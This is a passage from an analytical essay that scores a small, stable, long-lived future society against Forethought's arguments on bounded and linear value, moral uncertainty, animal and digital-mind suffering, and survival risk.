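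He also thought there was at least a 1% chance that some living people would survive that long, and with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they might. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover 100 light years in a thousand years, and there are more than 10,000 stars within that distance (own calculation). It isn't obvious what people would gain from those stars. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, though he thought advanced technology might turn extra resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives. The person-affecting case for expansion therefore depends on what growth would do for people already alive.

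Many people also doubt that adding happy people makes the world better, even if they don't think outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. They think we have reason to make people happier, but not to create additional happy people. If they are right, a settled galaxy is no better than an empty one, and the future in the running example loses nothing by staying small.

The philosopher John Broome has shown that this view is hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with an even better life. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, but the second is clearly better, since that person is better off and nobody is worse off. A defender can avoid the contradiction by saying that a world with extra people is incomparable with the world without them, meaning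 that it is not better, worse or exactly as good. The running example would then be incomparable with a settled galaxy, so the defender could not call it far worse or give it a score close to 1.

Other critics accept that scale matters but fear that expansion would multiply harms. Settlers might take wild animals with them, and Dickens thinks a galaxy full of humans and wild animals could be worse than extinction. Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge into different species and cultures that were too far apart to share a government and had good reason to fear each other, which could lead to vast wars.

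Suppose a settled universe would be either very good or equally bad. On the total view, expansion is then worth the risk if the chance of the good outcome is above 50%. If suffering counts for 100 times as much as happiness, the chance has to be above 99% (own calculation). This is a serious reason not to expand soon, or not until we know much more.

This doesn't raise the running example's score much, however. The best feasible future is defined as one of the rare futures that go extremely well, so a settled universe can be the standard even if most attempts at settlement would end badly. The score changes only for someone who thinks that even the best attempt would contain suffering that no amount of happiness could make up for. That person might prefer 10 billion people on one planet to any number of settled galaxies, but would still have to consider how much suffering that planet contains.

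## Moral failures that health and wealth would not remove

Ten billion people could be healthy, rich and content while other beings on their planet suffered enormously, or while they missed the best things life could offer. These failures matter even on views where nothing is lost if civilization stays small.

### Wrongs that earlier societies did not see

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from history that a society can easily overlook its own worst features. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and ranks fixed at birth. Often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong. People kept these arrangements because of their moral beliefs, not because of scarcity, and more wealth need not have changed those beliefs.

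Many moral views condemn the present world just as strongly. From a religious point of view, most people may be following the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists to extreme inequality, and people who care equally about all countries to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These views partly contradict one another, but if any of them is right, the world today is deeply flawed in a way that billions of people don't recognise. In the running example, those children would be saved, but most of the other objections would still apply.

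This history gives us good reason to distrust a contented majority, but it doesn't prove that every society has a hidden catastrophe. An optimist can reply that people eventually recognised many of the old wrongs, and that a rich society with AI advisers would recognise the rest sooner.

### Farmed and wild animals

Growing wealth has not reduced the killing of animals so far. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by only 0.87%. About 79 billion were chickens. Rosado (2026) estimates in *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined* that egg production killed another 14 billion animals, although many people assume it kills none.

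Farmed fish are more numerous still. Fishcount estimates that 130 billion were slaughtered in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion (*numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*). The number rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019 (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*). Fishing boats also caught an estimated 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019 (Mood and Brooke, 2024, *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*).

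Excluding wild fish, people kill about 28 farmed animals a year for every human alive. At that rate, the running example's 10 billion people would kill more than 280 billion a year, and someone who lived for 1,400 years would account for about 40,000. If each animal suffered enough to cancel 13 good days of human life, their suffering would cancel all the human happiness in the running example. If fish feel nothing, each of the other animals would have to cancel 29 days (own calculations). Nobody knows how to compare a chicken's misery with a person's happiness very precisely, but neither figure seems absurdly high for an animal that is miserable its whole life.

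The inhabitants could easily afford to treat animals better. They might not want to, because farms are out of sight and the animals can't vote or complain. Rosado thinks technology could already prevent billions of deaths in egg production, and meat grown from cells might prevent far more if it were convincing. In the running example, people would have to develop these technologies before they stopped inventing, and then choose to use them.

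Wild animals are harder to help. Common-sense utopia is supposed to have both undisturbed nature and very little animal suffering. These may be incompatible, since many wild animals starve or are eaten soon after birth. People walking through a restored forest would mostly not notice this suffering. Some environmentalists would also object to any interference, and anyone who thinks wild animals mostly have good lives will not see their situation as a moral failure.

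### Digital minds

The running example doesn't mention digital minds, but AI systems would probably do much of the work in a world without poverty. Digital minds are still largely hypothetical, according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), but in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital because they could multiply faster than humans, use less energy and live in many more environments.

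With numbers like that, even slight suffering could add up. If each person in the running example had 100 digital workers, and each worker's suffering was a hundredth as great as a person's happiness, the suffering would cancel out all the human happiness (own calculation, with invented values). Even if the workers didn't suffer, owners who treated them as ordinary software might leave them far worse off than they could have been. Switching them off might amount to killing them, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work.

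MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Such systems might then show less sign of mistreatment than a pig, which can at least squeal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some existing systems may already have wellbeing, but concedes that we may never know for certain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, one comment describes current designs as "very probably welfare-irrelevant", while another warns that treating advanced AI as a mere tool could normalise a moral catastrophe.

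Society could also make the opposite mistake of attributing consciousness to AI systems that have none. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the researcher Anil Seth's concern that people will do this, and that they might then waste resources on the systems' welfare and find it harder to control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if digital beings could vote, their numbers would soon give them control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A society could avoid both mistakes by building only AI systems that clearly aren't conscious, if people can find a way to identify such systems.

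### Bans on the most valuable activities

Almost every country bans most recreational drugs, yet few people think this makes their country a tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a broadly liberal society might similarly ban the most valuable goods available to it because they seem unnatural or likely to undermine social order. It might forbid people from altering their brains to feel or understand more. In the running example, it might also forbid most couples from having a third child.

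How much such a ban would cost depends on how far the best experiences exceed ordinary ones. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he sometimes felt. Forethought suspects exaggeration, but also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. (An intense experience isn't always a valuable one, so this is rather weak evidence.)

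A society without disease would have cured Dostoevsky's epilepsy, along with the bliss it brought him. If it also banned every drug that could produce the same bliss, eventually nobody would know what they were missing. But some bans protect people, and a society can't permit everything that might turn out to be wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a society that tries too hard to avoid moral mistakes could become meddling or paranoid.

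### A mistaken idea of wellbeing

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experiences matter. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists think people do well when they get what they want. Today all three groups mostly recommend the same things, because health, money and education usually help people on each account.

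More advanced technology could separate happiness from goods such as friendship. Suppose the inhabitants of the running example cured loneliness with a pill and then stopped seeing their friends. A hedonist might think nothing had gone wrong, while an objective-list theorist would think they had lost one of the best parts of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more extreme version in which "happiness machines" feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Filling the future with these machines would waste almost all of its potential value if the objective-list theory is true. But if hedonism is true, a future of striving, art and friendship might waste nearly as much, because the same resources could have supported the machines.

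People in such a future would probably judge their success by what they already believed was good. For example, a government that cared only about pleasure could report record levels of it for a million years, even if other things mattered too.

### Multiplying the factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to explain how one failure could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They rate a future between 0 and 1 on each of N factors, which might include happiness, autonomy, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and multiply the ratings to get its value. They assume that the ratings are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average rating is then ½, so the average value of the future is (½)ᴺ.

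The last row of the table comes from their essay, and the others are own calculations.

| Number of factors | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 |

With five factors, half of all futures are worth less than 0.01, and three-quarters are worth less than 0.034. A few excellent futures pull the average up to nearly 0.034 (own calculation).

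We need to rescale these values before comparing them with scores on the gamble-based scale, where a best feasible future scores 1. In the five-factor model, the future at the 99.99th percentile has a value of about 0.64. After we divide by 0.64, the average score is 0.05 and about one future in 160 is mostly-great (own calculations).

One bad factor is enough to make the product of the ratings low, because no rating can exceed 1 and so the others can't make up for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of six factors rated 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Perfecting the five good factors would raise the product only to 0.03, while improving the bad one to 0.9 would raise it to 0.64 (own calculation).

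They compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing might be much closer to the average than to that of people with the best lives. This is plausible, but falling to an average level is a much smaller loss than 98% of the value. The comparison shows that one problem can do a lot of damage, which could be true even if the factors don't multiply together.

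### Problems with the model

The low averages depend heavily on the assumption that ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If health and wealth guaranteed at least 0.8 on each of five factors, with ratings spread evenly above that, the average value would be 0.59 (own calculation). Someone who thinks prosperity solves most moral problems would reject the first assumption, so the argument against their view has to rest on the evidence from history and modern farms rather than on the model.

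Real futures can also be worse than extinction, but the model can't represent them because it multiplies positive ratings, and the product is always positive. Allowing negative ratings doesn't help, because two negative ratings multiply to a positive one, so a society that was terrible in two ways could seem good. Leaving out futures worse than extinction makes the model too optimistic. If 99% of futures followed the five-factor model and the remaining 1% had a value of −5, the average would be slightly below zero (own calculation).

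The model assumes that the factors are independent, which makes it too pessimistic if a wise society tends to do well on several at once. Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, raised this in an August 2025 comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. He argued that if value depends on very many independent factors, any improvement still leaves many others badly wrong. He thought much more is at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill replied that this argument holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five, and that people could also improve several factors together.

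In the extreme case, a society does equally well on all five factors. The average value is then 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent factors. About 13% of futures are worth more than 0.5, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when the factors are independent (own calculation). MacAskill notes the awkward implication that a single ruler who might get everything right could be better on average than many decision-makers who each get some things right. He is wary of acting on it because centralised power has a terrible record.

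Recent history suggests that health and wealth are fairly weakly linked to moral progress. The number of farmed fish killed rose ninefold while people on the whole became richer and healthier.

Some goods can also replace others. A person with little interest in music may get as much from friendship or gardening. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, while acknowledging that this view is unpopular in ethics and economics. The table compares multiplying two ratings with adding them at half weight each, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 (own calculation).

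| Happiness | Freedom | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

If we rate a future's happiness and freedom from 0 to 1, a future of happy people with almost no freedom is nearly worthless when we multiply the ratings, but about half as good as possible when we average them. If both ratings are spread evenly and independently, half of all futures score at least 0.5 when we average, but only 15% do when we multiply (own calculation).

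Neither method suits all four failures. Bans and mistaken ideas of wellbeing lower the quality of everyone's life, so it makes sense to multiply by them. The suffering of animals and digital minds doesn't make a happy person's life any less happy, so we should subtract it from the total. Subtracting also allows the total to fall below zero.

### A checklist for any proposed future

These questions apply to any description of a good future. The right-hand column answers them for the running example.

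| Question | Running example |
|---|---|
| Which animals live there, and how do people treat them? | Not specified; today's diet would mean more than 280 billion farmed animals killed a year |
| Who does the work, and could anyone tell if the workers were suffering? | Not specified; probably AI systems |
| What can't people do, and would they know what they were missing? | They can't invent new technology or, in most cases, have a third child; other bans are not specified |
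| Do lives go well on all three accounts of wellbeing? | Health helps on all three, but happiness and friendship are not guaranteed |
| Would people who got one of these right probably get the others right? | Unknown, because the example doesn't specify who governs |

We can turn the answers into a number by giving a score of 1 to a society with the same size and duration as the running example but none of these failures. This sets aside the running example's small size. Suppose bans and a mistaken idea of wellbeing each reduce the quality of human life to 0.9 of what it could be. If no animals or digital minds suffer, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If people eat as they do today, and each farmed animal's suffering cancels five good days of human life, we subtract 0.39 and get 0.42. If it cancels 13 days, the score is about −0.2, which is worse than extinction (own calculations, with invented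 values). All three societies fit the description of the running example.

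## Which moral views count it as near-best

With no suffering animals or digital minds, the running example scored 0.81 on the checklist, but only because the checklist compared it with societies of the same size. If larger societies are possible, its score depends on how quickly value grows with resources. On a linear view, a civilisation with twice the resources can achieve twice the value, however large it already is. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, and a small society might already be close to it. (Someone with a person-affecting view can mostly ignore this dispute, since they care about what the example does for people who will exist anyway.)

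Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view, say below 1%, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome. On an "easygoing" view, they are likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They considered futures of every size, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to the running example, whose small size makes it worse on some views and better on others.

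### Linear views

On the total view, value rises linearly with resources, at least at very large scales. The running example therefore scores about one part in 10²², its share of the stars in the reachable universe. If value instead rose with the square root of resources, without any upper limit, the score would still be only one part in 10¹¹ (own calculation).

On a linear view, a near-best future also requires people to use nearly all their resources in the best possible way, and the best uses may be far better than the rest. Forethought argues that if each region of space contributes separately to the total, some arrangement of matter and energy must be the most efficient, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it were Bostrom's software minds, with 10²⁵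 around each star and each as happy as a person, the running example's score would fall to one part in 10³⁷ (own calculation).

Nobody knows whether the best uses are that much better than ordinary ones, but this uncertainty does little to support counting a stable, lifespan-extending future as near-best. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the best use of a star is twice as good as an ordinary use, and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good. On average, they should expect it to be about a hundred times as good (own calculation, with invented values).

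A footnote to the essay suggests a possible exception. Someone with a linear view might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, or about cooperating with civilisations too distant to contact, by reasoning about what each would do for the other. Extra resources would then matter less and less, because people would try the most promising methods first. But people would still have to pursue something very specific and unusual, and the inhabitants of the running example, who have stopped developing technology, seem unlikely to be doing so.

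### Why many people want a limit

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would refuse that gamble, and Forethought treats their refusal as a central reason to think value has a limit.

Supporters of a linear view can reply that it only ranks outcomes, so they can add a rule against taking such gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a problem remains, because the gamble is still far better than the guarantee on this view.

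MacAskill's discomfort with the linear view also arises when the probabilities aren't tiny. In an online symposium in March 2025, he compared a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that gave a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble is twice as good on a linear view, but he found choosing it problematic. He added that views on which extra value counts for less are also really problematic, and that he saw the whole subject as a mess.

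Variety is another reason to think value has a limit. If a second copy of a life adds less value than the first, further growth will add little once a civilisation is large enough to contain nearly every kind of life worth living. This doesn't obviously make the running example near-best, because ten billion people on one planet with fixed technology would probably experience much less of the possible variety than a larger society that kept changing.

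### A limit on the value of the whole universe

According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future. An upper limit on value makes almost no difference to these arguments if it applies to the universe as a whole, even though it looks like a good way to resist them.

Suppose the value of the universe is G/(G + 1,000,000), where G is the amount of good in it, and other civilisations already contribute a million units, which puts the value at half its upper limit. If humanity adds 100 units, the value rises 99.995 times as much as if humanity adds 1 (own calculation). The curve is practically straight over such a small range, so the running example again scores about one part in 10²².

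Denying that there is much life elsewhere would avoid this result, but Forethought points out that on leading theories the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, which makes a vast number of other civilisations very likely. It is also rather strange for the case for a quiet life on Earth to depend on whether there are aliens we will never meet.

### A limit on what humanity adds

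The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. A small society can then do well if the limit is low enough.

To see how low, suppose value is n/(n + h), where n is the number of happy people alive at any time and h is the number at which value reaches half its limit. The table (own calculation) assumes that both societies last a billion years without suffering and that the best feasible future comes very close to the limit.

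| Halfway population (h) | Running example, 10 billion people | Common-sense utopia, 100 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 25 billion | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 100 billion | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A view can therefore count common-sense utopia as near-best and the running example as barely mostly-great. For the running example to be near-best, the halfway population must be at most about 1.1 billion (own calculation). A happy world with about as many people as lived in the early nineteenth century would then have to achieve half of everything humanity could ever achieve.

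If common-sense utopia scores 0.8 and extra people never add more value than earlier ones did, the running example could score anything from 0.08 to 0.8, depending on the shape of the curve (own calculation). The upper end has some plausibility, because people who feel that a happy society of 100 billion is about as good as a society can be would probably feel the same about 10 billion. But they would probably also feel the same about 10 trillion, so this intuition helps little in deciding where to put the limit.

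If the limit is extremely high, the view is practically linear for a small society. If it is low, one might expect nearly every future to be either close to the best or close to worthless, but Forethought finds this argument inadequate in *Beyond Existential Risk*, partly because future civilisations will also contain bad things.

### Combining the good with the bad

A bounded view can combine good and bad in two ways. The separate method applies the curve to the total good and to the total bad, then subtracts the second result from the first. The joint method subtracts the total bad from the total good, then applies the curve to the difference.

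Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one with 5 units of good and no bad. On the curve x/(x + 1), the two methods disagree about which future is better (own calculation).

| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 good, no bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The separate method counts the single unit of bad as a disaster because the first unit matters most. The ten units of good are already on the flatter part of their curve, so losing half of them makes little difference.

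The next table applies the same curve to larger futures. One unit of good is the amount of happiness in the running example, so that example is halfway to the limit. In the column headed "Separate, no limit on bad", only good has a limit, and each unit of bad subtracts a full point (own calculation).

| Future | Good | Bad | Separate | Separate, no limit on bad | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
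| Running example, no suffering | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Running example, 1% as much suffering as happiness | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Running example with today's diet, if each farmed animal cancels five good days | 1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Settled Milky Way, 1% as much suffering as happiness | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 0.00 | about −1 billion | 1.00 |
| Settled universe, one part in 10²² bad | 10²² | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

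The last row is Forethought's main argument that the separate method is fussy. The total good is as close to its upper limit as it could be. But since one planet's worth of happiness was enough to get halfway to that limit, one planet's worth of suffering is enough to get halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars therefore falls just below mostly-great if only one of them goes wrong. That is like spending about four millionths of a cent of today's $400 trillion world wealth on bad things (own calculation; the essay's figure is even smaller, apparently because of a mix-up between dollars and cents).

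On the separate method, a small future has a large advantage because it contains less suffering in total. The running example with 1% as much suffering as happiness is worth 0.49, while a galaxy-sized future with the same proportion is worth almost nothing. If there is no limit to how much suffering can count against a future, the galaxy-sized one is far worse than extinction.

Small futures look even better if some suffering is unavoidable. Suppose every feasible society has at least 1% as much suffering as happiness. The ideal society then has 100 billion people, ten times as many as the running example, and any further growth makes things worse. That society is worth 0.82 and the running example is worth 0.49, so the running example achieves about 0.6 of the best feasible value (own calculation). The best feasible future could therefore be about the size of common-sense utopia, and the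 running example would be mostly-great but not near-best.

That result depends on what counts as one unit of suffering. OscarD, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, finds the separate method implausible partly because it is unclear whether to add up moments, whole lives or galaxies. If we count moments, every toothache in the running example goes on the bad side, but if we count whole lives, a person who has a toothache and is otherwise happy for 1,400 years adds only to the good side. This objection is serious because the method's result can depend entirely on which unit we choose.

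The joint method avoids the toothache problem, and Forethought accepts that it is probably easygoing. Its problem is "scale-tipping". If a vast future has a million units of good and a million units of bad, they cancel out and its value is 0. One extra unit of good would raise that value to 0.5, and nine extra units would raise it to 0.9 (own calculation). Nine more happy planets could therefore make a civilisation with a million planets' worth of agony near-best, when without them it would be no better than extinction. The running example's score can't change this much unless its people's lives change enormously, but anyone who uses the joint method to defend the example must also accept its implications for vast futures.

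### Multiplying average wellbeing by population

OscarD suggested avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a curve that flattens as the population grows. In a civilisation of millions of planets, nine happy ones barely change the average or the population, and so barely change the value.

MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a simple view of this kind. He also listed its weaknesses. The view must apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes practically linear. It makes the value of one group of people depend on how others are doing, and it probably implies that near-term extinction would be good in expectation.

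This may still be the most favourable view for the running example. Suppose we average over whole lives, and the curve is already flat at the 7 million billion people who live in the running example over a billion years. More people then add nothing, but longer lives add a lot. If lifetime wellbeing rises in proportion to lifespan, the running example is about nineteen times as good as a society of 73-year lives, and it could be near-best unless people could live much longer still. If a best feasible future had lives of 14,000 years, the running example would score only 0.1 (own calculations).

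Counting animals could change this conclusion. If people keep today's diet, about 40,000 farmed animals die for every person who lives and dies in the running example, so an average over all lives would depend almost entirely on the lives of chickens and fish.

### What a limit costs

If we cap the value of what humanity adds, we can end up preferring a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose there is an even chance that a distant civilisation contains 10 units of good, and otherwise it doesn't exist. Plan A adds 10 units either way. Plan B adds 21 if the distant civilisation doesn't exist and 1 if it does. The universe is equally likely to end up with 10 or 20 units under plan A, and with 11 or 21 under plan B. Whatever total we hope to reach, plan B is at least as likely to reach it. Yet on the curve x/(x + 1), humanity's contribution is worth 0.91 under plan A and only 0.73 on average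 under plan B (own calculation). Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and it is a serious drawback for an easygoing view.

It is also hard to decide whether badness should have a limit. Forethought argues that any meaningful lower limit has terrible implications. On the separate method, extra suffering hardly counts when a world is close to the limit, so adding any amount of torture can be worthwhile if it also adds a little happiness. On the joint method, a world with 1,000 more units of bad than good has a value of about −0.999. A coin toss between cancelling all that suffering and multiplying it by a trillion has an expected value of about −0.5, so it counts as a great improvement (own calculation).

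Without a lower limit, the view tends to favour extinction. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a chance of the worst of just over one in 10,000 outweighs a near-certainty of the best. The running example's small size helps again, because its worst version is much less bad than a universe full of misery. Suppose it is worth 0.5 if its people are happy and −1 if they are all as miserable as they could have been happy. It is then better than extinction if the chance of misery is below one in three. If misery were 100 times as bad as happiness is good, the chance would have to be below about 0.5% (own calculations). Someone who holds this view and fears very bad outcomes could reasonably hope that civilisation stays small.

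### Dividing confidence between views

Most people aren't certain of any of these views, so they may want to combine the verdicts. Forethought illustrates this with an example that gives three views equal confidence. In the table, 0.0001 stands for any very small number. The view with a limit only on good weighs good and bad together.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
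|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits on good and bad | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit on good only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it only just counts as mostly-great. The running example averages only 0.19 if it scores 0.29 on both views with limits, as it did on the curve where common-sense utopia scored 0.8. Even if it scored a perfect 1 on both views, its average would be 0.67. Someone using this method would have to be at least 90% confident in views that score the running example very highly to call it near-best (own calculations).

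However, the method assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on every view. The views themselves don't support this assumption, because each one lets us compare its own gaps with each other but not with the gaps on another view. Averaging across the views is therefore like averaging prices in three currencies without knowing the exchange rates.

Changing the exchange rate gives a very different answer, even with the same views and the same confidence in each. Suppose all three views agree on the gap between extinction and common-sense utopia, which we set at 1. A best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1.25 on the other two, for an average of about 3,334. Common-sense utopia therefore scores 1/3,334, or about 0.0003, instead of 0.533 (own calculation).

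MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method that gave 0.533 because of how it treats discoveries about the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the method would then have given the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of a known size. It seems absurd that a view on which size matters should lose nearly all its influence because the universe is larger than expected.

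They consider two alternatives more plausible. Variance normalisation rescales the views so that a typical difference between outcomes, one standard deviation, counts equally on each. The pairwise approach matches two views on outcomes where they seem to agree. The view without limits and the view with a limit only on good both count suffering in full, so we can match them on suffering. The two views with limits agree about good futures, so we can match them on those. On either approach, the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is larger on the view without limits, so that view has more influence when we compare good futures.

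A footnote to the essay gives a reason to doubt this. If people had to divide influence between moral views before knowing what the universe was like, supporters of an unlimited view would want most of their influence in universes that could contain far more value than ours, perhaps infinite value. They might therefore give up nearly all their influence here. Forethought doesn't settle whether this argument is right, but if it is, the running example's prospects could be considerably better.

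The choice of exchange rate also matters to Carl Shulman's objection that much more is at stake in worlds where a good outcome is easy to reach. MacAskill accepts this argument if the outcome is easy to reach because people will converge on the right values, but not if it is easy only because value has a low limit. In the second case, the argument would require the distance from 0 to 100% to matter equally on every view, an assumption MacAskill calls "a big mistake" in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. He thinks it seems natural only because of the notation.

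### A safer plan and a bolder one

Forethought compares two plans to show how much these methods matter. The safer plan has a 5% chance of a best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder plan has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, the scores above give these results (own calculation).

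| View | Safer plan | Bolder plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Simple average of the three | 0.53 | −333 |

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, common-sense utopia is worth so little that the safer plan amounts to a 5% chance of success. If both are limited, the safer plan is modestly better. If only the good is limited, the 10% chance of dystopia outweighs everything else and also dominates the simple average.

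The pairwise approach reverses the result. We have to multiply all the unlimited view's scores by 10,000 so that its score for the worst feasible future matches the third view's. The averages are then about 168 for the safer plan and 1,667 for the bolder one (own calculation). Forethought also finds the bolder plan far more attractive on the pairwise approach, but with variance normalisation the two plans are close, with the safer one slightly ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no strong conclusion about which plan is better.

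The safer plan is less attractive if it leads to the running example instead of common-sense utopia. If the running example scores 0.29, the safer plan's value on the view with both limits falls from 0.77 to 0.31, below the bolder plan's. The safer plan stays ahead only if the running example scores at least 0.61 (own calculations). Someone can therefore accept a limit on value, reject wild gambles, and still think it worth taking a substantial risk to avoid ending up with a society this small.

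### Should a demanding standard guide anyone?

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026), a reader called Rafael accepted that most plausible views are fussy but questioned what follows in practice. Forethought doubts that humanity will reach a near-best future. If people will probably miss it, he suggested, they might do better to keep improving their society until it is very good and hard to damage, even if something much better was possible.

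Moorhouse replied that nobody has to choose whatever plan gives the highest chance of a great future, especially if it means concentrating power and hoping that the rulers choose well. The plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one to carry out, either. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will mostly involve doing similar things.

That hope seems reasonable for the next few decades, when almost everyone can agree on preventing tyranny and disease. It is less convincing for a society that is already healthy and rich. *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, discusses cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the best outcome. People in the running example could be in that position, since they might have to give up some safety and comfort before they could build anything better.

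## How long it could last

A society that gives up the chance of something better should at least be safe. The running example lasts "up to a billion years", and most of its scores so far assume the full billion. Even a tiny yearly risk of destruction would make surviving that long extremely unlikely.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a society faces the same risk of destruction r every year, its chance of surviving t years is about e^(−rt), and it lasts 1/r years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it needs a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 billion.

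The same risk shortens individual lives. People in the running example have a yearly death risk of about 0.07%, mostly from accidents. If there is also a 0.1% yearly risk of a collapse that kills everyone, life expectancy falls from about 1,400 years to 1/(0.0007 + 0.001), or about 590. These life expectancies and the table are this report's own calculations.

| Yearly risk of total collapse | Average duration | Chance of lasting a billion years | Life expectancy |
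|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | practically none | 590 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | practically none | 1,250 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | practically none | 1,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 37% | 1,400 years |
| 7 in 10 billion | 1.4 billion years | 50% | 1,400 years |

How much risk is acceptable depends on whose lives count. For people alive today, a yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 would shorten their expected 1,400 years by only about a tenth. On the total view, even a yearly risk of 1 in a million is ruinous, because the society would contain on average only a thousandth of the life it could have had in a billion years (own calculations).

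### Asteroids, volcanoes and the Sun

An asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits Earth about once every 150 million years, so we could expect six or seven impacts over the period in the running example. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that the impact at the end of the Cretaceous seems to have killed every land mammal heavier than five kilograms.

Supervolcanoes erupt far more often, perhaps once every 17,000 years, though the true interval could be three times longer or shorter. Humans survived one such eruption about 74,000 years ago, at Toba in Indonesia. But about 59,000 of them would occur in a billion years. For civilisation to have an even chance of surviving them all, each eruption's chance of ending it would have to be below about 1 in 85,000 (own calculation).

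Toby Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites research that puts the yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, based on past disasters and how long mammal species usually survive. That is an upper limit, so the true risk could be much lower. But if Ord is right, natural disasters alone would probably end the society in the running example within a few million years, unless its people could protect themselves better than we can.

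People in a stable future could prepare for a volcanic winter by storing several years' food, which takes no new technology. Deflecting a large asteroid would take new technology, so they would need to develop it before they stopped inventing. Thorstad points out that Ord and others advise against research on deflection, because people with mining or military aims could also use the technology to send asteroids towards Earth.

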